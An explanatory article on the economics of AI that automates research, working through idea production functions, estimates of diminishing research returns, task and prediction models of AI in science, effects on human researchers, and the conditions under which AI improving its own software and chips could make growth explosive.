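# AI that automates research: its economic effects, and whether humans keep control of civilisation's development

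## How research drives economic growth

AI that automates research is software, sometimes joined to laboratory robots, that does work scientists and engineers now do, such as proposing hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Economists care about it because new ideas account for much of the long-run rise in living standards, and so far people have done the work of finding them. If machines take over that work, technology and income may grow faster, perhaps much faster. People may also lose income and influence over firms, states and culture, since a good part of both comes from being needed. Both possibilities rest on an older economic theory of how research turns into growth.

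### Why ideas differ from other inputs

An hour of work in the United States around 1990 produced roughly ten times as much value as an hour of work a century earlier. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) attributes much of this improvement to better instructions for combining the same raw materials. For example, the main visual use of iron oxide was once as a pigment, but engineers later coated plastic tape with it to record films.

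Most inputs are rival, meaning that one person's use of them prevents everyone else's. A lathe, for example, can be in only one workshop at a time. Instructions, such as a design, are unusual because they are nonrival, so any number of factories can follow the same design at once. Skill is rival, like the lathe. A person who can add is in one place at a time, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die.

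In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers can use the same design, so the firm doubles its output without any more design work. If the firm also doubled the design effort and got a 30-megabyte drive, twice the inputs would yield three times the storage. Economists call this increasing returns, and it comes entirely from the design being nonrival.

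The same property makes it hard to pay inventors. If drives sold for the cost of making one more, revenue would cover the factory and wages but leave nothing for the designers. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents, which let them charge more than that cost. Nobody may sell a patented product without the inventor's permission, but other inventors can read the patent and learn from it. This speeds up research, but the original inventor earns nothing from it, so the market in the model puts too little skilled labour into research.

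Nobody can count ideas across a whole economy, so economists infer them from what is left over. They write output as

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, with α at one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. TFP is the usual measure of technology, though a rough one. As a residual it also picks up measurement errors and any gain from moving workers to better-run firms.

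### The idea production function

Romer also contributed an equation for how A grows. In his model, the flow of new designs equals a constant times the number of skilled people in research times the stock of existing designs. The stock is included because an engineer today can draw on more knowledge than an engineer with the same years of schooling could a century ago. The growth rate of technology is the flow of new designs divided by the stock, so it is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate permanently.

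Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth followed largely from the form of his equation, calling it "more like an assumption than a result". He chose that form partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

Charles Jones, another growth economist, thought the evidence was there. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, recount his argument of 1995: the number of Americans in research and development (R&D) rose over the twentieth century, and growth stayed at around 2% a year. On Romer's equation it should have accelerated. Jones loosened the equation, and his version underlies most later work on AI and growth:

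dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function. On the left is the rate at which new ideas arrive. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. (A constant in front, which only sets the units, is left out.)

The exponent λ measures how much the flow of new ideas increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because teams duplicate one another's work, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling the flow of ideas requires four times as many researchers.

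The exponent on A measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new research, and β measures how strongly returns diminish. Many papers write φ for 1−β. When β = 0, the equation is Romer's. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier knowledge still makes researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling with a fixed workforce. When β is above 1, past discoveries are a net hindrance, as would happen if people made the easy discoveries first.

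Long-run growth follows in two steps. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = R^λ / A^β

For g to hold steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same pace. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times g. Setting them equal,

g = (λ/β) × growth of research effort = r × growth of research effort.

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort. If r is positive and research effort grows at a constant rate, technology growth eventually settles at the steady rate. When technology grows faster than this, the denominator of the fraction that determines growth rises faster than the numerator, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, the numerator rises faster and growth speeds up.

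A one-off doubling of the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate in Romer's model. In Jones's model, growth speeds up for a while and then gradually returns to its old rate, leaving technology 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. Technology keeps growing in that model only if research effort keeps growing.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The size of r is an empirical question, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure what underlies it. The paper defines research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers, and tracks it over time for individual products, firms and industries as well as for the whole economy. It finds that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply.

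"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives computer chips as its clearest example of falling research productivity. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to it.

For the United States as a whole, the estimate of β is about 3.1 (or φ = −2.1, as Almeida and colleagues report it) with λ set to 1, which makes r about 0.32. After each doubling of technology, the next 1% of growth takes between eight and nine times as much research effort. The choice of λ doesn't change the estimate of r on a steady path, where r is technology growth divided by the growth of research effort. Someone who prefers a λ of 0.5 has to halve β as well to fit the same history.

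When r is 0.32, research effort that grows 4% a year makes technology grow about 1.3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 50 years. If the number of researchers stops growing, they still produce new ideas in the equation, but the next doubling takes about 190 years and the one after that about 1,600.

Research can have a high return even as the yield per researcher falls. The number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold over some 45 years, or 6 to 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of around 5 for chips. The economy-wide figure is an average over fields that differ enormously, so applying it to a particular field, including AI research, requires checking that it fits.

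Some economists doubt that research yields are falling because ideas are getting harder to find. Ang and Madsen (2015), as summarised by Almeida and colleagues, used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and estimated a φ of 0.98, close to Romer's value. They argue that a bigger economy has more kinds of product, so researchers are spread more thinly across them. This may partly explain the falling yield in whole economies, but it explains the case of chips less well, because those researchers all worked on one line of product and the yield still fell.

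Klüppel and Knott (2023) go further and find a φ between 1.02 and 1.24, which means a β slightly below zero and no depletion of ideas. They agree that aggregate research productivity has declined, but speculate that this is because firms have become worse at R&D and the balance has shifted too far from development towards research, much of it outsourced to universities. If they are right, part of the decline is reversible and 0.32 understates what well-organised research could return. But the decline and the historical ratio of growth to research effort are not disputed, so 0.32 is a sensible starting value for the whole economy, with a wide margin around it.

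### When the supply of researchers runs short

In this model, research effort is the number of people times the share who do research, adjusted for how well trained they are. The share cannot pass 100%, and people cannot spend their whole lives in school. Once the share and the level of training stop rising, research effort can grow only if the population grows.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) found that most past American growth came from sources of this temporary kind. According to his figures, quoted by Almeida and colleagues, population growth accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the average 2% a year over the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, rising research intensity and a better match of people to jobs. With a return of one third (nearly the same as the 0.32 above) and a population growing 1% a year, living standards grow by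 0.3% a year in the long run. Jones calculates that if population shrinks by 1% a year, world growth will fall to zero between 85 and 250 years from now.

Jones lists forces that push the other way. Poverty in China and India and barriers against women kept many talented people out of research. Bringing them in would raise research effort for a long time, though their number is limited. The other force is AI that augments or replaces researchers, which differs in kind from drawing on a limited number of people.

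A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and nobody can copy one. Once a skill exists as software, it is a design in Romer's sense, and copies cost next to nothing. The computers that run those copies are still rival and expensive, but they are capital, so a society can build more of them by investing more. If machines could do everything a researcher does, and their number grew 25% a year, an r of 0.32 would give technology growth of about 8% a year instead of a fraction of 1%. There is also a feedback loop, because better technology raises output, higher output funds more machines, and those machines do more research.

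The weak spot in that calculation is the phrase "everything a researcher does". Economists handle it by splitting the work of producing a good or a discovery into tasks, such as designing an experiment and running it. The value of automating one task depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, σ is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. Romer gives trucks and trains as an example of close substitutes (high σ), and computers and communications networks as an example of complements, where each is worth little without the other (low σ).

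In the standard formula, the gain from automating some research tasks depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose a discovery needs two equally important tasks, and one unit of each produces one unit of discovery. If machines multiply the first task by 100 while people continue the second at the old rate, output rises about 30-fold when σ is 2 and 10-fold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, even if machines multiply the first task by a million. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is indispensable, and whichever one stays scarce is a weak link that sets a ceiling on output.

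### Intelligence explosions and explosive growth

In 1965, long before economists described this feedback loop for AI, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the passage and argue that even after machines have taken over the work, the explosion could be stopped if ideas become harder to find or by a shortage of some other input. In the terms above, Good assumed that research effort R rises with A and that β and σ are no obstacle. The outcome depends on whether the extra research that each improvement makes possible outweighs the extra difficulty of the next.

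Writers on AI and growth use the word "explosion" in two senses, which has caused confusion. In the mathematical sense, growth is explosive when it keeps speeding up until output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology and starts at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the one after that 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so this result is a sign that the model stops describing the world before that date.

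In the looser sense, which Almeida and colleagues take from earlier writers, growth is explosive when gross world product rises by 30% a year or more. At that rate the world economy would double about every two years and eight months. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts growth in the United States at roughly 2% a year over 150 years. An economy that grew at a steady 30% for a century would meet the threshold but never explode in the mathematical sense. The economy in the example, which is due to reach infinity in year 50, would be well below the threshold for its first fifteen years, growing at less than 3% a year.

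## How AI can do research: performing tasks and choosing what to test

Economists model AI's role in the idea production function in two main ways. In some models AI takes over research tasks from people, while in others it predicts which experiments will succeed, so that laboratories waste fewer tests. The choice of model affects how much growth to expect from AI and how much demand to expect for human researchers.

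### Machines take over research tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the standard model of AI as a research worker. They see AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago. Parts of research were automated before AI. For example, computers already analyse data and solve equations, and machines sequence genomes.

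In the model, a new idea requires many different tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, after which capital can do it. The model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so every task is indispensable. The history of computing offers some support for this assumption. The fastest machine of 2016 did more than a hundred billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, a British computer of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up.

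Automation matters because capital, including machines, grows along with the economy, while the population grows slowly if at all. Once machines take over a task, slow population growth no longer limits how much of it gets done.

When σ is below 1, a single batch of automation raises growth only temporarily. Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks and automation then stops. Researchers can concentrate on the other half, so ideas arrive faster for a while. But the number of machines keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so the human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. As long as β is above zero, the level of technology ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate falls back to where it was. If σ were exactly 1, the same batch would raise the growth rate permanently. If σ were above 1, research could do without people, and adding machines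 would eventually achieve as much as automating every task.

For growth to stay higher when σ is below 1, tasks have to keep passing to machines. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the long-run growth rate of technology (with λ set to 1) is

g = r × (growth in the number of researchers + contribution of automation)

The contribution of automation is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 1 − σ.

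Suppose σ is 0.5, the number of researchers grows 1% a year, and machines take over 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. Researchers then have fewer tasks to cover, so the number of people on each task grows an extra 0.5% a year. There are also 0.5% fewer human tasks each year to slow the rest, which adds another 0.5%. Effective research effort therefore grows 2% a year instead of 1%. With the economy-wide r of 0.32, technology growth doubles from 0.32% to 0.64% a year.

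Automation offsets diminishing returns by making research effort grow faster than the number of researchers, though each advance still takes more effort than the last. The handover in the example is slow, with machines needing about 140 years to take over half of the tasks. Some automation of research has presumably been going on for decades. If so, past growth already includes its benefit, and AI would lift growth above its old trend only if machines take over tasks faster than they used to.

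### When machines do all the research

If machines can do every research task, research effort is the capital that society devotes to research, and higher output pays for more of that capital. Aghion and colleagues first consider an economy that makes its goods from only labour and ideas. Growth in that economy is explosive if β is below 1, that is, if past discoveries help new research more than they hinder it.

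The threshold is easier to reach when capital also helps to make goods, because a new idea then leads to extra investment, which raises output again. In terms of r, their general condition for explosive growth with fully automated research is that

loop strength = r / (labour share in goods production)

is above 1.

If r is 0.32 and the labour share is 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology first raises output by 1%. Part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output further, until output and capital are both up by 1/0.6, or about 1.67%. Since capital does the research, research effort also rises by 1.67%, which eventually improves technology by another 0.32 × 1.67, or 0.53%. The next round adds 0.28% and the one after that 0.15%. Each round is about half the size of the last because the loop strength is 0.53, whereas in an explosion each round would be larger than the one before.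 The total improvement in technology settles at about 2.1%.

The long-run growth rates follow from the output equation. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output grows at the rate of technology growth divided by 0.6, plus population growth. If the population and the number of researchers both grow 1% a year, the yearly rates are:

| | Technology | Output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
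| People do the research | 0.32% | 1.53% | 0.53% |
| Machines take over gradually, as in the example above | 0.64% | 2.07% | 1.07% |
| Machines do all the research | 0.69% | 2.14% | 1.14% |

Income per person would double in about 60 years instead of 130. That's a large gain, but growth would still be far below the 30% a year that some writers call explosive. Automating the last research task also adds surprisingly little to what gradual automation achieves. Once machines do all the research, the number of machines becomes the limit, and capital can't outgrow output for long.

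The calculation leaves out two things that could make growth faster. The first is the effect of the handover itself. If it multiplied research effort by ten, technology would eventually be about 2.1 times as high as otherwise, even before counting the loop's effect, and growth would stay above its long-run rate until then. The second is progress in AI. The table assumes that a given sum buys the same amount of machine research every year, but better or cheaper AI would strengthen the loop. So would several research sectors contributing to one another's progress.

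Almeida and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations with American data. They model AI that makes each researcher more productive, AI that adds to the effective number of researchers, and AI that helps researchers build on earlier ideas. They find that AI alone may not be enough to keep the growth of ideas accelerating, and that an explosion requires combinations of parameters that they consider unlikely.

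Disagreement over whether the loop strength could exceed 1 is mostly about how quickly research gets harder, and much less about how many tasks AI can do. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which growth explodes even though machines do only half of the tasks in both goods production and research. The example assumes that σ is 1, in which case the loop strength is r times the automated share of research, divided by the labour share. It also assumes that β is 0.5, which makes the loop strength 2. With the estimated β of 3.1, the loop strength in the same half-automated economy is 0.32.

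The estimate of β comes from research by people and may not apply to machines. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, which may not hold back an AI system that can take in far more than a person. The other is that people found the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing: AI may be a better fisherman, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". If the burden of learning explains much of the difficulty, r could be higher for machines than it has been for people. It would have to rise from 0.32 to above 0.6 for automating general research to cause an explosion by itself.

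### AI predicts which candidates will work

In the task model, AI supplies more research effort. The forecasting models deal with how well researchers direct that effort. They start from the view in Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that people make new ideas by recombining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells his example of Edison, who got the idea of lighting homes with electricity by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

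Combinations of ideas are plentiful. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. *Recombinant Growth* therefore argues that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, later treated each combination as a random draw, where progress means drawing something better than the best so far. He found that a fast enough increase in the number of combinations can sustain growth even if excellent ideas are very rare, though somebody still has to find out which ones are excellent.

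*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models AI as a way to choose what to test. In its example, an innovator is looking for a drug molecule that binds to a given protein. If a molecule can include or leave out each of 30 building blocks, there are over a billion possibilities, and each test costs money. The innovator uses a predictor to estimate every candidate's probability of success, then tests the most promising first. The search ends with the first success, or when the next candidate's probability of success times the payoff from a success is less than the cost of a test. The predictor can be a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI system. Better predictors make success more likely, shorten the search and raise the expected profit.

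Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate molecules and 10 of them would work, but nobody knows which. If chemists test them in random order, they need 91 tests on average to find one that works, and 90 of those fail. If an AI model first picks out 100 molecules that include 8 of the 10 good ones, and the chemists test only those, again in random order, they need about 11 tests on average, and about 10 fail. The model cuts the number of failed tests by almost nine tenths, even though 92% of its picks don't work.

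If the company's laboratory can run 100 tests a year and has a steady supply of problems like this one, its discoveries rise from about 1.1 a year to 8.9. With a perfect predictor, every test would succeed, and the laboratory would make 100 discoveries a year. The company would then have to run more tests to make more discoveries, because neither better AI nor a longer list of candidates would help. Agrawal and colleagues therefore warn that the gains from AI may not arrive without heavy investment in testing capacity.

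They also compare running many tests at once, which saves time, with running them one after another, which lets the scientist stop at the first success. Faster tests help the sequential method more, so laboratories may settle into running either slow tests in large batches or quick tests in sequence. Governments have begun to subsidise a move towards quick, sequential testing. In 2023, for example, Canada made a large grant for "self-driving labs", in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the AI system learns from the result.

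The basic version of the model favours AI in some respects, by assuming that a positive test is never wrong and that no rival is working on the same problem. It also assumes that the innovator tests only to find a success and never to improve the predictor, which works against AI. In an extension, scientists can test unlikely candidates from parts of the search space where they have few data. More tests fail in the short run, but later predictions improve.

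Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Overall research productivity is the product of the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the whole. But a stage's productivity can have a ceiling. In the drug example, better designs raise the number of successes per test, which can never exceed one. Any further gain has to come from the other stages.

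The model also uses Romer's equation for new knowledge, so a one-off gain raises the growth rate permanently. That equation matters more than anything about AI in the model. If β were 3.1 instead, an eightfold gain like the one in the drug example, applied to every field of research, would eventually make technology about twice as high, and growth would then return to its old rate. A predictor that improves once is like a single batch of automation. It would have to keep improving to keep growth higher, and it can only improve so far.

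### Near and distant combinations

Cheaper search may also change what people search for. Bazzichi and colleagues ask whether AI leads firms to attempt riskier combinations of ideas or safer ones. In their model, each firm chooses the distance between the ideas it tries to combine. Distant combinations succeed less often, but add more to knowledge and earn more profit when they succeed. AI does a given share of the research tasks at a lower cost than people, which makes every combination easier and proportionally helps distant ones most.

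As these assumptions suggest, AI makes research bolder up to a point. But the model also includes competition. A successful firm has a monopoly only until the next innovation displaces it, and new firms enter research whenever it is profitable. A distant combination also creates more opportunities for later innovators, so a bold firm helps its rivals.

AI can further weaken the incentive to pursue distant innovations, as a simple calculation shows. With an interest rate of 5% and a 5% yearly risk of displacement, a monopoly that earns 1 a year is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10. If a distant innovation has a displacement risk of 7.5% because it gives rivals more to build on, each unit of its yearly profit is worth 8, a fifth less. If AI then speeds up everyone's research so that both risks quadruple, to 20% and 30%, the values fall to 4 and about 2.9, and the gap between them grows from 20%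 to almost 30%.

Firms move towards nearer combinations when this growing penalty outweighs AI's extra help with distant ones. This is more likely if breakthroughs give rivals a lot to build on and if AI makes rival innovations arrive much faster, which happens when entry is easy and researchers don't get in each other's way much. If breakthroughs gave rivals no extra opportunities, more AI would always favour distant combinations.

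In the main simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms pursue more distant ideas as AI takes over more tasks, until it does about 80% of them, and then pursue less distant ones. The growth rate of knowledge keeps rising past that point because the smaller innovations arrive more often. In an alternative simulation with larger gains from distant ideas, stronger openings for rivals and less crowding, the turning point comes at about 25%. Growth keeps rising until AI does about 70% of the tasks, then slows. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not forecasts.

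The reversal also depends on this particular account of competition. Bazzichi and colleagues describe work by the economist Joshua Gans (2025) that reaches the opposite conclusion. In his models, AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. Weak AI makes work in familiar areas easier and so favours incremental research, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to attempt something more novel. Published measurements find that AI users in science study a narrower set of topics, but either account could explain this, and so could the fact that AI works best where data are plentiful. The competition account seems more plausible for companies that depend on patents than for university scientists, who don't lose a monopoly when someone builds on their work.

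In the model, firms ignore the benefit that their discoveries bring to later researchers and consumers, so they choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society. Bazzichi and colleagues prove this for the case in which a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 170%, which must cover almost any real discovery. They suggest that longer protection for innovators would encourage bolder research. In their simulations, cheaper AI instead leads more firms to enter and makes innovations smaller, but growth is still faster.

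### How many human researchers?

The task model implies that people remain necessary as long as they do at least one indispensable task. When σ is below 1, automated tasks become cheap, and much of the money goes to the work machines can't do. In a simulation of goods production by Aghion and colleagues, workers keep about two thirds of total income even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, provided that automation doesn't outpace investment by too much. Applied to research, this would mean well-paid scientists doing an ever narrower range of work. Human researchers would no longer be needed if machines then learned the last task.

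Incentives could reduce demand for researchers before that. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation takes two steps, one by machines and one by people. The faster machines finish their step, the sooner a rival's product replaces a firm's own, and the less the firm earns from paying people to do the human step. In the extreme case, the return on human research falls to zero and growth gradually stops.

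Bazzichi and colleagues set σ to 1, so indispensable tasks no longer protect researchers' share of spending. People's share of research spending then equals the share of tasks they still do. In the main simulation, AI costs a fifth as much as labour. If AI's share of tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the number of people on each project falls by nearly three quarters. The number of projects would have to almost quadruple to keep the same number of researchers employed.

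When AI only forecasts, the effect on jobs depends on the cost of testing. In the drug example, AI cuts the number of tests per discovery from 91 to 11, so a company with a fixed list of problems needs far fewer people to run them. But if each test costs 2% of the prize, 91 tests cost almost twice what the prize is worth, and nobody starts the project without AI. With AI, the tests cost about 22% of the prize, so the company starts the project and hires testers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) study a multi-stage search of this kind in *Superhuman Science*, and the published version of the paper confirms that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

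Agrawal and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about people's role in research. They expect human judgment to remain indispensable in at least some stages of science, especially where data are scarce, and they expect larger gains from AI when more scientists are expert in using it. On that view, AI makes scientists more productive and raises the value of those who can work with it. But they assume the role for human judgment in their model, over a horizon of about ten years, and accept that AI may eventually acquire that judgment. Self-driving labs already combine prediction with testing. If they also learned to choose the questions and judge the answers, AI would be doing every research task, and demand for human researchers would be what the task model predicts under full automation.

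## When automated research speeds itself up

The earlier calculation for fully automated research, in which each round of the feedback loop was about half the size of the last, assumed that the machines never got better at research. But researchers keep improving both AI software and the chips it runs on, and AI could take over that work too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add both technologies to a growth model and work out when the combined loops make growth explosive. On their figures, surprisingly little automation is enough, but the figures are uncertain and give little indication of timing.

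### One technology that improves itself

Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and a fixed set of computers runs the AI systems that do all the research on it. Whenever A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of research and growth speeds up.

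Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If β is 2 (r = 0.5), the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. If β is 1, every doubling takes a year. If β is 0.8 (r = 1.25), each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into just under eight years. Writers on AI often call the end of such a sequence a singularity. The acceleration is self-sustaining because it needs no extra people or computers.

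The loop is weaker if AI can do only some of the research tasks. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Under that assumption, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f%, where f is the share of tasks that AI does, and the condition for acceleration becomes r × f > 1. If r is 1.25, AI would have to do more than 80% of the tasks to meet this condition.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that models of this kind describe growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

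### Software and chips help each other

The amount of AI labour in an economy depends on three things multiplied together: the efficiency of the software, the computing power that a given sum buys, and the amount society has spent on chips. A 1% rise in any of them means 1% more AI labour.

Suppose that AI does all the research on software and that r is 0.6. An extra 1% of AI labour improves software by 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and the gains die away. The same would happen if AI did only chip research, also with an r of 0.6. But if AI does both, 1% more AI labour yields software that is 0.6% better and chips that are 0.6% better, so the next round starts with 1.2% more AI labour. The round after that starts with 1.44% more. Two technologies that would each slow down alone can therefore accelerate together. The condition is

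r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) > 1

In other words, the help that the two fields give themselves and each other has to outweigh the diminishing returns in both.

### The loop through output and investment

Spending on chips depends on how much the economy produces. AI can raise output by doing production work or by doing general research, meaning research on everything except AI software and chips.

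If AI does all general research, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output and capital by 0.53%, as in the earlier calculation.

Suppose AI does a tenth of the production tasks that workers used to do. With a labour share of 0.6, 1% more AI labour directly raises output by a tenth of 0.6%, or 0.06%. Reinvestment raises this to 0.06%/0.6, or 0.1%. The labour share cancels out, so the contribution of production equals the share of those tasks that AI does. If machines did all production work, doubling the number of machines would double output, including the output of new machines. In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

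Adding up the contributions gives the calibrated condition for explosive growth:

1·f(software) + 5·f(hardware) + 0.53·f(general research) + 1·f(production) > 1

| Sector | Coefficient | Origin of the coefficient | Automated share needed if nothing else is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 1 | Return to research on a chess program | about 100% |
| Hardware research | about 5 | Return to chip research under Moore's law | 20% |
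| General research | 0.53 | Economy-wide return of 0.32, divided by the labour share | Impossible |
| Production | 1 | Machines that help to make more machines | 100% |

If AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, the contributions are 0.13, 0.65, 0.07 and 0.13. They sum to 0.98, so the economy is about at the threshold of 1. Two thirds of the total comes from hardware research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. The coefficients above give five times the effect, and hardware research has about ten times the effect only when compared with general research.

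Growth rises steeply as the economy approaches the threshold. If each round of gains is half the size of the last, an initial gain of 1% eventually becomes 2%. If each round is nine tenths the size of the last, it becomes 10%. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating a further 5% of tasks would make growth explosive.

In another case, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other sectors. The sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, this economy reaches a singularity within six years.

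Thresholds as low as 13% depend on the assumption that σ is 1, so that no task is indispensable. The chip industry gives some reason to doubt that assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. With a measured return of 5, those tools would have needed to do only a fifth of chip research to set off an explosion, and none occurred. The tools may have done less than that, or the measured return may already include their help. They may also have sped up part of the work while people still limited the rest. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

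### How reliable are the coefficients?

The software coefficient is based on Stockfish, a chess program. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) converted the program's gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power, counting a gain of about 100 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, as a doubling of efficiency. They then estimated how this efficiency responded to research effort.

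Chess is convenient to study because developers can test a change by having the program play its older version. Research on general AI has no test this simple, and many of its experiments need expensive computing power. The estimates also differ widely between kinds of software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, quote returns of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs. This range includes a coefficient of 1, but also values on both sides of the threshold.

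The evidence for general research is weaker than the figure of 0.32 suggests. Erdil and colleagues refitted the American data used by Bloom and colleagues and got a return of about 0.25. More seriously, they found only weak statistical evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. But the return to general research hardly affects the result, because general research contributes only 0.07 of the 0.98 in the 13% case and 0.03 of the 1.33 with full software automation.

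Errors in the hardware coefficient matter far more. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who say such estimates change when research effort is measured in other reasonable ways, especially for Moore's law. The figure of 5 also covers all inputs to chip research, including equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that if human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about 3. The data come from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, which they may not be able to do for much longer.

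If the hardware coefficient is 3 and the software coefficient is 0.8, as for chess, the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from 13% to about 19%. With full software automation, the sum falls from 1.33 to 1.03. Growth is still explosive, but a slightly lower return in either field would prevent it.

### Why crossing the threshold does not set a date

The condition determines whether each round of improvement is larger than the last, but not how long a round takes or how fast progress is at the start. In the example of one self-improving technology, an r of 1.25 led to a singularity in just under eight years when λ was 1 and the first doubling took a year. With the same r, the wait is about fifteen years if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, or if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years. With an r of 1.03 and a first doubling of one year, the wait is about fifty years. Davidson and colleagues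 say that an economy close to the threshold may need many decades.

Historical data do little to settle this, because steady growth can be used to estimate r but not λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of American data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two.

The six-year figure also depends on AI progress being very fast from the start. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI. According to their column, the total computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Part of the growth in chips comes from companies spending a rising share of their money on them, which can't continue forever.

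A doubling every seven months means that computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year, spending on chips still has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. Spending that started at 1% of an economy's output would equal all of it in a little over five years, unless output had grown very quickly too. The simulation's starting point also implies implausibly high rates of investment. The six years are best read as an example of how fast growth can be in the model. The slower version in the paper's appendix is a better guide to how the loops might work in an economy that also has to feed and house people.

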